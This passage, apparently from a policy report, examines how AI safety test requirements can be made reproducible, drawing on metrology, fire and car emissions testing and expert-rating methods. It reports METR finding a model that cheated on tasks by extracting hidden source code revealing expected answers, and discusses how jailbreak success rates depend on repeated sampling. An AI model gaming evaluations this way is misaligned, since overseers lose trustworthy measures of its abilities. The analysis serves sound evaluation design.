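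Metrologists therefore often attach a condition. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, includes a sample rule that permits simple acceptance if the expanded uncertainty is less than a third of the tolerance. Expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95 percent of the plausible values. For the 5 percent limit, this condition would require a standard deviation below about 0.83 points, and so around 680 prompts. If differences in protocol contributed 3 points, no number of prompts would be enough.

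Guarded acceptance protects the user by making the acceptance limit stricter than the legal one. The gap between the two is the guard band. If errors follow a normal distribution, the guard band should be about 1.645 standard deviations wide to keep the risk of passing an unacceptable model below 5 percent. With 200 prompts and a true rate of 5 percent, the standard deviation is 1.54 percentage points, so the guard band is about 2.5 points. Developers may then pass a model only if the measured rate is below about 2.5 percent, which means at most four harmful answers. A recent proposal for cyber tests has a similar effect because it compares a confidence bound with the limit.

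Guarded rejection protects the producer instead. OIML uses the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded it, they should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. With a guard band of 2.5 points above the limit, Developers A and B would fail a model only if more than 15 of its 200 answers were harmful. The table compares the three rules for a model that should pass and one that should fail.

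| Rule | Harmful answers allowed in 200 | Chance that a model at 4% fails | Chance that A and B disagree about the model at 4% | Chance that a model at 7% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 4 | 90% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Simple acceptance | 10 | 18% | 30% | 17% |
| Guarded rejection | 15 | 1% | 1% | 67% |

Under guarded acceptance, the developers appear to agree more often mainly because both now fail a model that meets the legal limit. The guard band has moved the disagreement to safer models. For a model with a true rate of 2 percent, disagreement rises from under 1 percent to about 47 percent. This may be worthwhile if passing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying an acceptable one, but it doesn't make the requirement more reproducible overall.

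With a larger sample of 5,000 prompts, the guard band shrinks to half a point, and a model with a true rate of 4 percent passes about 96 percent of the time. Guarded acceptance therefore gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, because imprecise measurements make it harder to pass. Under guarded rejection, a developer with a borderline model would benefit from testing as little as the rules allow.

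The requirement needs to give the formula for the guard band as well as the permitted risk. The example calculated the standard deviation from the 5 percent limit. A developer that used its own measured rate instead would get a smaller standard deviation whenever that rate was below the limit, and could pass a model with six harmful answers. A model exactly at the limit would then pass about 12 percent of the time, although the developer believed it was holding that risk to 5 percent.

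Even with a common formula, laboratories with different uncertainties would have different acceptance limits. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by setting a maximum acceptable uncertainty, usually from the combined results of laboratories in its quality-assessment rounds, and multiplying it by 1.645 to get one guard band for all laboratories. An AI regulator could do the same with the results of an interlaboratory study, but it would first have to tighten the protocol. With a total standard deviation of 3.3 points, the guard band would be about 5.4 points, which is wider than the 5 percent limit, so even a model with no harmful answers would fail.

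OIML also describes an approach common in electrical testing, in which laboratories control the instruments, environment, procedures and staff competence so closely that they can treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible and use simple acceptance. An equivalent AI requirement would specify the harness, prompts, grader and sample size tightly enough that the remaining variation rarely changed a verdict. This is easier for developers to apply than a guard band, but it works only if someone has shown that the remaining variation is small.

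### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

Metrologists call the chance of passing a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For a given test, reducing one increases the other. OIML gives the example of a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors fall outside the specification. After inspection with guard bands, the factory accepts 84 resistors, of which only one is bad. It rejects the other 16, but seven of those are good. Losing seven good resistors costs little. Rejecting a good AI model delays its release or adds unnecessary safeguards, while the consequences of passing a bad one depend on what harm the test was meant to prevent.

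ILAC holds that the recipient of a verdict should take the risk, because the recipient chooses the decision rule. That works when a factory orders a calibration for its own use. In AI testing, the developer usually orders or runs the test, while members of the public bear much of the risk of a false pass. If the developer could also choose the rule, it would have an incentive to choose guarded rejection. ILAC accepts that laboratories must follow a decision rule set by legislation, and AI testing is a good case for setting one that way.

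ILAC also expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before any measurement. Otherwise Developer A could see that its model had given seven harmful answers and then argue for simple acceptance.

ILAC describes a scheme that adds conditional pass and conditional fail to the usual verdicts, for results within a guard band on either side of the limit. In a related food safety example from OIML, a laboratory screens animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect only from 2.37 and then runs a confirmation test. An AI requirement could likewise start with a test of 200 prompts and add one of 5,000 if the first result is close to the limit. It would have to specify in advance what counts as close and how to combine the results. If only failures led to a second test, a developer would get an extra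 chance to pass.

### Rare but severe failures

A limit of 5 percent makes sense for moderately harmful answers, but for severe failures, such as complete instructions for a biological weapon, a legislature might want a limit of one in 10,000 or lower. Most tests would then find no failures, which is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p is the value for which this probability equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

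Zero failures in 200 prompts therefore supports only an upper bound of 1.5 percent. To support a limit of one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If one prompt fails, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, and the developer needs roughly 47,000 prompts in total. A limit of one in a million requires three million prompts without a failure.

Small tests for rare failures can be highly reproducible and almost useless. Suppose the limit is one failure in 100,000 prompts and the true rate is one in 10,000, ten times too high. If developers A and B each run 200 prompts and pass their models when they see no failure, both will pass about 96 percent of the time. If they each run 10,000 prompts, they will disagree about 47 percent of the time. A regulator that judged protocols only by how often developers agreed would choose the smaller test, even though the larger one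 is much better at detecting the problem.

The grader also has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as a severe failure, it will produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 answers, and the model will almost certainly fail under a rule that allows no failures. People can check the 30 alarms by hand but can't easily check the other 29,970 answers for missed failures, so the protocol should also require testing the grader on known failures.

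The 3/n rule assumes that prompts are drawn independently from the requests that matter. Thirty thousand rewordings of 100 questions contain much less information than 30,000 different questions, and a result with no failures could reflect a poor choice of the 100. The assumption fails altogether for a determined attacker, who keeps changing requests until one works. A bound on the failure rate for ordinary requests gives little protection against such an attacker. A better measure might be how long a skilled team needs to get past the safeguards. A requirement based on that measure would have to specify the team's skills, tools and budget instead of a number of prompts.

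## What engineering standards show about precision

The 3-point spread between developers in the earlier examples was an assumption. Engineers in other fields have measured such spreads for decades, and have also seen exact, well-run tests produce wrong verdicts for reasons other than chance.

### National fire tests

European countries used to have their own fire safety tests and classes for building products. *The Development of a European Fire Classification System for Building Products* (Sundström, 2007) reports that nobody could translate data from one country's system into another's.

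By 1968 an international group had sent samples of 24 combustible materials to West Germany, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Each country ranked them by its own standard test, from 1 (most combustible) to 24 (least). The American fire scientist Howard Emmons reported the results, and Orphanides (1973), in *Foreign Technology Concerning Fire Safety Aspects of Polymeric Materials*, reproduces some of them. One country ranked phenolic foam, a rigid plastic used for insulation, as the most combustible, while another ranked it 23.5, tied for the least. Babrauskas (1990), in *Modern Test Methods for Flammability*, calls the relationship between the national results "almost completely random".

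The national tests of that period each specified a quantity, a procedure and a limit, so two laboratories in one country could probably agree on a rating. The rating meant little in another country, however, because the tests differed. A British test applied a flame to a clamped sample for 10 seconds and rated the plastic "self-extinguishing" if the burn stayed under an inch and the sample went out within five seconds of the flame's removal. The equivalent American test used the same term but applied the flame for 30 seconds and had different criteria. Other countries measured different quantities. The Soviet test divided the heat that a burning sample produced by the heat that the flame supplied, and classed the material as incombustible if the ratio was below 0.1.

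It could also mean little in a real fire. According to Babrauskas, the US Federal Trade Commission considered ratings such as "self-extinguishing" misleading, and in 1973 it sued several plastics manufacturers and ASTM, the American standards body. ASTM had to withdraw some test methods and change others.

*National Standard Fire Tests in Small Scale* (Östman and Nussbaum, 1987) compared national tests with an experiment closer to a real fire. Samples of 13 wall and ceiling materials, each from a single lot, went through seven small-scale tests from five countries. In the experiment, the same materials covered the walls and ceiling of a small room. A burner in one corner gave off 100 kilowatts, rising to 300 after ten minutes, and the experimenters timed how long the room took to reach flashover, the point at which a fire suddenly involves the whole room. The table shows five of the materials.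 In each national system, a lower number means a better class.

| Material | Time to flashover (min:s) | British surface-spread class (1–4) | German class (B1–B3) | Dutch flashover class (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid polyurethane foam | 0:14 | 4 | B3 | 4 |
| Expanded polystyrene | 2:12 | 4 | B1 | 1 |
| Spruce panel | 2:18 | 4 | B2 | 3 |
| Melamine-faced particle board | 7:45 | 1 | B2 | 2 |
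| Plain gypsum board | None | 2 | B1 | 1 |

All three tests identified polyurethane foam as dangerous. Expanded polystyrene got the worst British class and the best Dutch one, and Germany put it in the same class as gypsum board, which never reached flashover. The German test mainly measured the undamaged length of the sample, which was longer for polystyrene than for any of the other 12 materials. Östman and Nussbaum found that this length had no relation to flashover in the room. German laboratories could therefore have all measured the same length and still approved a material that brings a room to flashover in about two minutes.

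Class limits caused further disagreement. Östman and Nussbaum cite an earlier comparison that found a surprisingly high correlation between some national methods, but much of it disappeared once the results were sorted into classes. Two AI benchmarks could likewise rank models in nearly the same order and still disagree on whether many of them pass, because each benchmark has its own limit.

### Validating a common test

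Babrauskas describes how to validate a small, cheap fire test. Engineers start with the physical processes that matter in a fire and design a test around them. They then burn products ranging from the worst to the best at full scale and measure those processes. They run different versions of the small test on the same range of products and keep the version that best matches the full-scale results, in both the numbers and the ranking of products. Babrauskas considers a full-scale room fire the only test that needs no validation against another test, provided that the room and the fire fairly represent the real hazard.

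European regulators took a similar route to a common test, the Single Burning Item (SBI) test, which exposes two panels in a corner to a flame and measures the heat they release. Messerschmidt describes its development in *The Capabilities and Limitations of the Single Burning Item (SBI) Test*. Nine official laboratories from nine countries began work in 1994, and the first round robin, or interlaboratory study, followed in 1997. National regulators chose the 30 products for it, which ranged from plasterboard to electric cables.

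The same products also went through the full-scale room test, where they fell into four groups: those that reached flashover within two minutes, between two and ten minutes, between ten and 20 minutes, and never. The main SBI measure is the fire growth rate, which Sundström defines as the maximum of the heat release rate divided by time. It matched the room results well for 26 of the 30 products, so the regulators could use the four groups to set the SBI's class limits. They chose the limits only after seeing which small-scale results went with which full-scale fires, and AI rule-writers could work in the same order.

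The match for 26 out of 30 products is somewhat less impressive than it seems. The regulators set the limits using the same 26 products, so the match is not an independent check on the limits. They also left out the other four products when they reported how well the two tests agreed. One of the four, a steel-faced sandwich panel with an expanded polystyrene core, caused flashover in the room, but more than half of the laboratories measured very little heat from it in the SBI test.

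Messerschmidt explains that in a large fire, the steel buckles, the joints open and gases from the hot core ignite. The SBI's flame and samples are too small to buckle the steel much, so most panels with combustible cores get the highest class. Messerschmidt worked for Rockwool, which sells a competing kind of insulation, but she cites two studies by fire researchers that also found a very weak correlation for these panels. An appeal by insulation manufacturers for a different test failed, mainly because most member states saw no need for one. An AI test with too small a token budget could similarly miss a danger.

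The SBI standard came out in February 2002 with only very general instructions for mounting a sample. Manufacturers of thermal insulation began using it for official product markings the next month. Some experts thought that a laboratory should test insulation inside a complete wall, where the flame wouldn't touch it. Others wanted the product exposed directly to the flame. The committee for insulation products didn't receive confirmation until 2006 that the second reading was correct. One reason for choosing that reading was that laboratories had tested the products that way in the round robin. AI rules leave a similar question open if they don't specify whether a model's safeguards should be on during the test.

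For biological risk, computer tasks for novices are roughly equivalent to small fire tests, which are cheap, and laboratory trials to full-scale tests, which are closer to the real hazard. The two studies of novices discussed earlier can't show how well one kind of test predicts the other, because they used different tasks and models. To find out, researchers would need to run both kinds of test on the same models, ranging from weak to strong.

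If they found a good match, developers could use the cheap test for most releases. European fire rules also cover cases where the small-scale test looks deficient. Under certain conditions, a manufacturer may use the full-scale test, but it must also report the small-scale result where relevant. An AI rule could let the regulator as well as the developer call for the expensive test, since a developer with a favorable result on the cheap test has little reason to ask for another.

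### Precision statements

Once engineers know that a method measures something relevant, they need to know how much its results vary between laboratories, which they can estimate with the ISO method described earlier or a similar ASTM procedure, E691. The samples should be homogeneous; otherwise, the organizer has to include their differences in the estimate of precision. This is easier with AI models, because a developer can send exact copies to every laboratory, whereas two pieces of chipboard always differ slightly. However, laboratories may not be testing identical models if they use a provider that changes the version or settings during the study.

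The organizer summarizes the results in a precision statement, which becomes part of the published method. For an AI test it might read as follows:

*Eight laboratories each tested five models three times under version 2 of the protocol. For models that solved between 20 and 60 percent of the tasks, the repeatability standard deviation was 2 percentage points and the reproducibility standard deviation was 5 points.*

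These figures are invented to illustrate how to use such a statement. If two laboratories test the same model independently, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is √2 times the reproducibility standard deviation. For normally distributed results, about 95 percent of differences lie within 1.96 of these standard deviations, so the usual limit on the difference is 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation in the statement. In this example, the limit is 14 points for two laboratories and 5.6 points for two tests in the same laboratory.

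Suppose Developer A reports that its model solves 38 percent of the tasks and Developer B reports 50 percent. The 12-point difference is within the 14-point limit, so it could easily arise even if the models were identical. A regulator shouldn't treat B's model as more dangerous on that evidence alone. If Developer A had recorded both results in its own laboratory, the difference would be well over the 5.6-point limit, and A should look for a change in the model or the procedure.

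The range in the statement matters because precision can vary with the item tested. Messerschmidt reports that, for the 26 ordinary products, the SBI was about as repeatable and reproducible as other tests that measure heat in the same way, but results for the sandwich panel and a polycarbonate panel varied widely. A precision statement derived from chat models might similarly be wrong for agents, which act through tools over many steps and so have more opportunities to diverge.

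BSI's *Guidance on how to conduct round robin tests* says that figures for repeatability and reproducibility help set uncertainty margins and tolerances, but that its method doesn't measure how much a product varies in production. Likewise, even a careful study of an AI test protocol can't show that the model a company releases is the one it tested.

A failed study can also be useful. If eight laboratories get very different results, the organizer can look for the instruction they read differently, rewrite it and repeat the study. The committee responsible for the SBI test started revising it immediately after publication to address such problems, and corrected both the equipment and the procedure. If an AI standard became law before such a study, developers would be left to discover its ambiguities while making release decisions.

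### Tolerances in car emissions tests

Fire laboratories in a round robin have little reason to prefer one result to another, but carmakers want low carbon dioxide (CO2) figures because European law limits the average CO2 emissions of the new cars they sell. For years the official figures came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), in which a car on rollers followed a fixed pattern of speeds.

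*Ending the cheating* (2018), a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that new cars' official emissions had fallen by 31 percent since 2000, but their emissions on the road had fallen by only 11 percent. Over that period, the amount by which road emissions exceeded official emissions grew from 9 to 42 percent.

A constant gap between official and actual emissions would have done less damage. If every car had emitted 40 percent more than its official figure, regulators could have tightened the limit to compensate, and buyers could still have compared cars. Because the gap grew, much of the apparent progress was not real. JRC, the European Commission's research centre, says the gap also makes competition unfair.

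The Dutch research organization TNO (2016) groups the possible causes into three main categories: the driving cycle represented real driving poorly, carmakers fitted technologies that saved more fuel in the test than on the road, and they exploited flexibilities in the test. The NEDC allowed wide tolerances in many conditions, and parts of its text were open to interpretation, so a carmaker could follow the rules and still choose the most favorable condition each time.

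Such choices add up, so they can shift a result more than random variation typically does. Suppose a procedure leaves ten conditions open, and each can raise or lower the result by 2 percent. If laboratories set each condition high or low at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the standard deviation of the results is about 6 percent (2 × √10). A manufacturer that benefits from a lower result and sets every condition to reduce it gets a figure 18 percent lower (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). An interlaboratory study with neutral laboratories would detect the random variation but miss the manufacturer's bias.

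The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer and more dynamic driving cycle, accounts for optional equipment and narrows many test conditions. The research organization ICCT found in preliminary official data for 2018 that cars' WLTP values averaged about 21 percent higher than their NEDC values. When Transport & Environment commissioned independent tests under both procedures, however, the results differed by only 2 percent on average, while the difference from carmakers' declared values was 19 percent. The two comparisons cover different cars, but together they suggest that how carmakers ran the old test was a bigger problem than its driving cycle.

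In ICCT's analysis of drivers' fuel records, the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions was about 14 percent for WLTP cars in 2018, compared with a high of around 40 percent under the NEDC. Fuel meters in cars registered in 2021 showed somewhat larger gaps of 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel cars, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The tighter WLTP procedure thus removed about half of the error or more. But ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, with data to 2024, finds that the gap is gradually growing again.

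The gap is much wider for plug-in hybrids, whose official emissions depend on an assumption about how often people charge them. CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* cites Commission data showing that they emitted about 100 grams per kilometre more than their official values, largely because drivers charged them less than the test assumes. Measuring emissions more precisely in the laboratory wouldn't correct that error, just as measuring a model's refusal rate more precisely wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about what people ask it.

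A developer that wants its model to pass a test of dangerous capabilities has the same incentive as a carmaker to exploit the test's tolerances. If a protocol allows between 100,000 and a million tokens, a choice of three harnesses and "reasonable" prompts, the developer can pick the combination with the lowest score and truthfully report that it followed the rules. Averaging many runs won't help. The simplest remedy is to fix each setting known to affect the score, or to require the permitted value that gives the highest score. A regulator could also have an independent laboratory repeat some tests and compare the results with the developers'. A consistent difference in the developers' favor would suggest that they were exploiting the tolerances.

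According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the Commission to monitor cars' fuel meters to ensure that WLTP test values remain representative of driving on the road. AI developers could make a similar check by comparing the rate of harmful answers in a test with the rate in a sample of real conversations. This would reveal a growing gap fairly soon for common failures, but nobody can wait for data from actual use when a failure could kill many people.

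### Goals without a test method

One possible response to exploited tolerances is to state only the goal. New Zealand tried something close to this when it adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. For example, the code required outer walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Official documents described some acceptable designs, but builders could propose others.

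Many houses had new kinds of cladding over untreated timber frames, and large numbers of them leaked and rotted. Few people could have objected to the requirement itself, but it was hard to apply. Councils and private certifiers had to predict whether an unfamiliar wall would stay dry for years, and a wrong prediction became visible only after people had moved in. Besides the vague wording, the untreated timber contributed to the damage, because it rotted faster than treated timber would have.

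A requirement that a model must not "substantially" help an attacker puts an assessor in a similar position. The assessor has to predict how people will use an unfamiliar product over time, with no agreed method and little feedback before release. A prescribed test would have caught some bad walls, but no single test covers the site, the design and the quality of the work, which also affected whether a wall was safe. New Zealand later gave designers a table for scoring features such as wind exposure and the width of the eaves, and higher totals required stricter construction. With such a table, designers consider the same features in the same way, which is a form of structured expert judgement rather than a measurement of leaks.

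### Structured expert judgement

Analysts of major industrial hazards have long relied on this kind of judgement. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organized a benchmark exercise in which expert teams analysed the same chemical plant, and later helped run a similar project called ASSURANCE. The teams' estimates of risk differed widely. The teams also differed in which accidents they considered, how often they expected each one and how they modelled the consequences.

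Teams are likely to disagree widely about risk because each estimate is the product of several uncertain numbers. To estimate how often a toxic cloud will reach a nearby town, a team might multiply the frequency of a pipe rupture by the chances that a valve fails to close, that the wind blows toward the town and that the alarm comes too late. If two teams differ by a factor of three on each of the four numbers, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 81, even though an outside expert might find each number reasonable. The teams can't determine by observation which estimate is right, because the accident may never happen at that plant.

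Car manufacturers use more tightly structured judgement. Under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles, analysts rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure (how often the relevant driving situation occurs) from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 is the hardest for drivers to control. Each scale also has a zero for hazards that need no further rating. A table converts the ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Using the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

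The standard's table assigns one level to each combination of ratings, but analysts can disagree about the ratings. Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway. One analyst rates severity 3, controllability 3, and exposure 4 because motorway driving is common, which gives level D. Another defines the situation as motorway driving in heavy rain with a truck close behind. That is much rarer, so the exposure rating drops to 2 and the level to B. The analysts agree about the fault, the injuries and the driver's chances of avoiding harm, but their results differ by two levels because one described the situation more narrowly.

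Small disagreements also accumulate. If two analysts have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of the three scales, independently of the others, they agree on all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), although some differences cancel out in the total. SAE, an engineering association, publishes guidance called J2980 to help analysts consistently rate hazards involving a vehicle's motion. Such guidance leaves less to individual judgment by giving analysts common methods and worked examples, but two people may still describe a new hazard differently.

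Agreement between analysts can be measured, though not with ISO 5725, which needs results on a continuous scale. A common alternative is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P is the share of cases on which two analysts agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose two panels judge the same set of AI models, and each finds that 80 percent of them need no extra safeguards. The panels would agree on 68 percent of the models by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84 percent, their kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Reporting only the 84 percent would hide how much of that agreement could be due to chance. Even high agreement beyond chance doesn't show that the panels are right, since they may have trained together and share the same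 mistakes.

### Which AI requirements are measurements

Some AI test scores can be reproduced across laboratories much as physical measurements can. If a program checks whether a model has retrieved a hidden file, any laboratory with the same tasks and settings can repeat the count. The share of break-in tasks solved is therefore similar to a fire test result, as is the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts if the laboratories use the same grader. Requirements based on these scores are worth wording exactly. The text should fix the settings, and the limit should reflect a precision statement from a study across laboratories. With a difference of up to 14 points between laboratories, a limit of 37.5 percent would be no more meaningful than one of 40 percent.

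Trials with novices and attacks on safeguards by skilled teams produce a number, such as a gain in accuracy or the hours needed to get past a safeguard, but that number depends on who takes part. Two developers can recruit from different groups, and an expert who has attacked one model learns tricks that work on the next. A rule can make these trials more like a fire test by specifying qualifications, training and time limits. Results will probably still vary more between laboratories than fire test results do, and because each trial is expensive, measuring that variation will take a long time.

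Other AI requirements call for judgement on questions such as whether safeguards are adequate, how likely a hostile group is to obtain a model, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. For these, a numerical limit like "a risk below one in 10,000 per year" may be less reproducible than it looks, because each developer would estimate the risk using its own assumptions, as the teams at the chemical plant did.

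For these requirements, specifying the assessment process precisely is more useful than setting a precise number. The rule can list the scenarios that everyone must consider, specify how narrowly to describe them, name the evidence that assessors must examine and define each rating with worked examples. Assessors should give their ratings separately before they discuss them, and the rule should specify what happens if they still disagree, for instance that the stricter rating applies. Developers shouldn't choose the assessors, for the same reason that carmakers shouldn't choose the test conditions. Before the rule takes effect, the regulator could give several panels the same evidence about the same models and calculate kappa. This would be a version of Diver's proposal to have people apply a rule to hypothetical cases.

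Many requirements combine both types. A developer may first measure how many break-in tasks its model solves and then judge whether its safeguards are strong enough for a model with that score. The requirement should state the two steps separately, with a verdict for each. If Developer A's model scores 45 percent and Developer B's equivalent model scores 40, the precision statement can show whether the difference matters. If A judges its safeguards adequate and B judges the same ones inadequate, running more tasks won't settle the disagreement, and the requirement must specify whose judgement counts.

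## Experiments that change one test setting at a time

A committee deciding which settings to fix in an AI test protocol can learn a lot by testing the same model twice with one setting changed. If the score barely changes, the protocol can leave that setting to developers. If the score changes by 30 points, two developers who choose differently may well reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Researchers have run experiments like this on most parts of an evaluation, but usually to compare models or attacks rather than to write safety rules.

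### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry its earlier thinking forward only by writing itself notes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes the record of a long game, a technique called compaction.

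The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the harness alone. The table compares the harnesses at the same reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
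| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores with the adapter are already close to 100. A committee that tested different levels only with the Provider Adapter would conclude that developers could choose any level, which would be a serious mistake if some of them used the Standard harness. An experiment that changes one setting shows its effect only for the fixed values of the other settings, so a committee should also test the most important settings in combination, as ARC Prize did.

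An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra make the finding credible.

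TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. When both models used the Standard harness, as Sol had in the original comparison, the improvement was 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

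### Token budget

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They allowed 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Published evaluations typically allow far fewer, such as about 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and a million for FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems).

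Scores on both those benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, as they did on command-line and cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. A model usually has no comparable way to check its answer to a medical question.

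McFadyen and colleagues also used compaction and let models submit answers repeatedly, so comparing their final scores with published ones would reflect several changes at once. But they recorded each model's score at every budget along the way, and a single model's scores can be compared with only the number of tokens used changing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI study of simulated network attacks, a type of test that a recent proposal for a cyber limit also relies on. In that study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still increasing at the highest budget. If the 59 percent is a relative gain, it is roughly like completing 16 steps of a 32-step attack instead of ten.

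Newer models usually benefit more from large token budgets, so a budget that is adequate for today's models may understate the abilities of the next ones. Tasks are also getting longer. The Decoder reports that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A protocol with a budget of 10 million tokens could therefore never show that a model can do a week's work. A formula that ties the budget to how long each task takes a person would probably stay useful longer than a single number.

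The rule must also specify what a model is told during the test. McFadyen and colleagues ran five of the benchmarks in two versions. In one, the model was told only that the system had saved its answer, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct. This feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Feedback is realistic in a break-in test, because an attacker can see whether the break-in worked, but someone who asks for advice on growing a virus may not find out for days whether the advice worked.

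### The number of attempts

Studies of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, often report an attack success rate, in theory the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often measure different things, even within the same study.

In one experiment on Llama 2, an older model from Meta, one jailbreak method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and another on 31 percent. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one. If each response has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98 percent, so the first method could have succeeded more often without being a better attack.

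Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to another version of Llama 2, 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, a grader judged at least one response harmful. An earlier study that took one response to each of the same requests found a rate of 31 percent. The two experiments used different graders and probably different temperatures, so repetition may not account for all of the 52-point gap.

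In a more controlled experiment with 100 requests, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20 percent at most temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. Some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally at higher temperatures. A request with a 2 percent chance of success adds little to the rate for single responses, but it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Two developers using different temperatures could therefore get similar results under a rule about single responses but different results under a rule about repeated attempts.

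### Cheating and grading

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

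METR estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR left out the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. All three estimates come from the same attempts, so the treatment of cheating alone changed the result by a factor of at least 24. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks. OpenAI reports that excluding successes obtained by cheating cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from roughly 13 hours to about six.

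Counting cheating as failure makes sense for ordinary software tasks, which test whether the model can do the work. It makes less sense in a break-in test, because a model that finds a flaw in the test environment has shown some of the skill being tested. The requirement should define cheating with examples and specify how to count it in each kind of test and who decides unclear cases.

The grader makes errors too, and their effect depends on the type of error. Let α be the true rate of harmful answers. The measured rate will on average be

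measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a grader that is 80 percent accurate on two models can still rank one above the other when their true rates are both 50 percent. For example, if the grader catches 90 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, the measured rate will be 60 percent. If those figures are 76 and 16 percent for the second model, its measured rate will be 46 percent. Similar errors occur in practice. They cite a jailbreak study in which the graders often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

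When harmful answers are rare, false alarms matter more than missed cases. In the earlier example, the limit is 5 percent and the model's true rate is 4 percent. Suppose Developers A and B use graders that each catch 90 percent of harmful answers. A's grader wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones, so A measures about 4.1 percent and passes the model. B's grader wrongly flags 3 percent, so B measures about 6.5 percent and fails it.

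### Prompt wording, access and repeated runs

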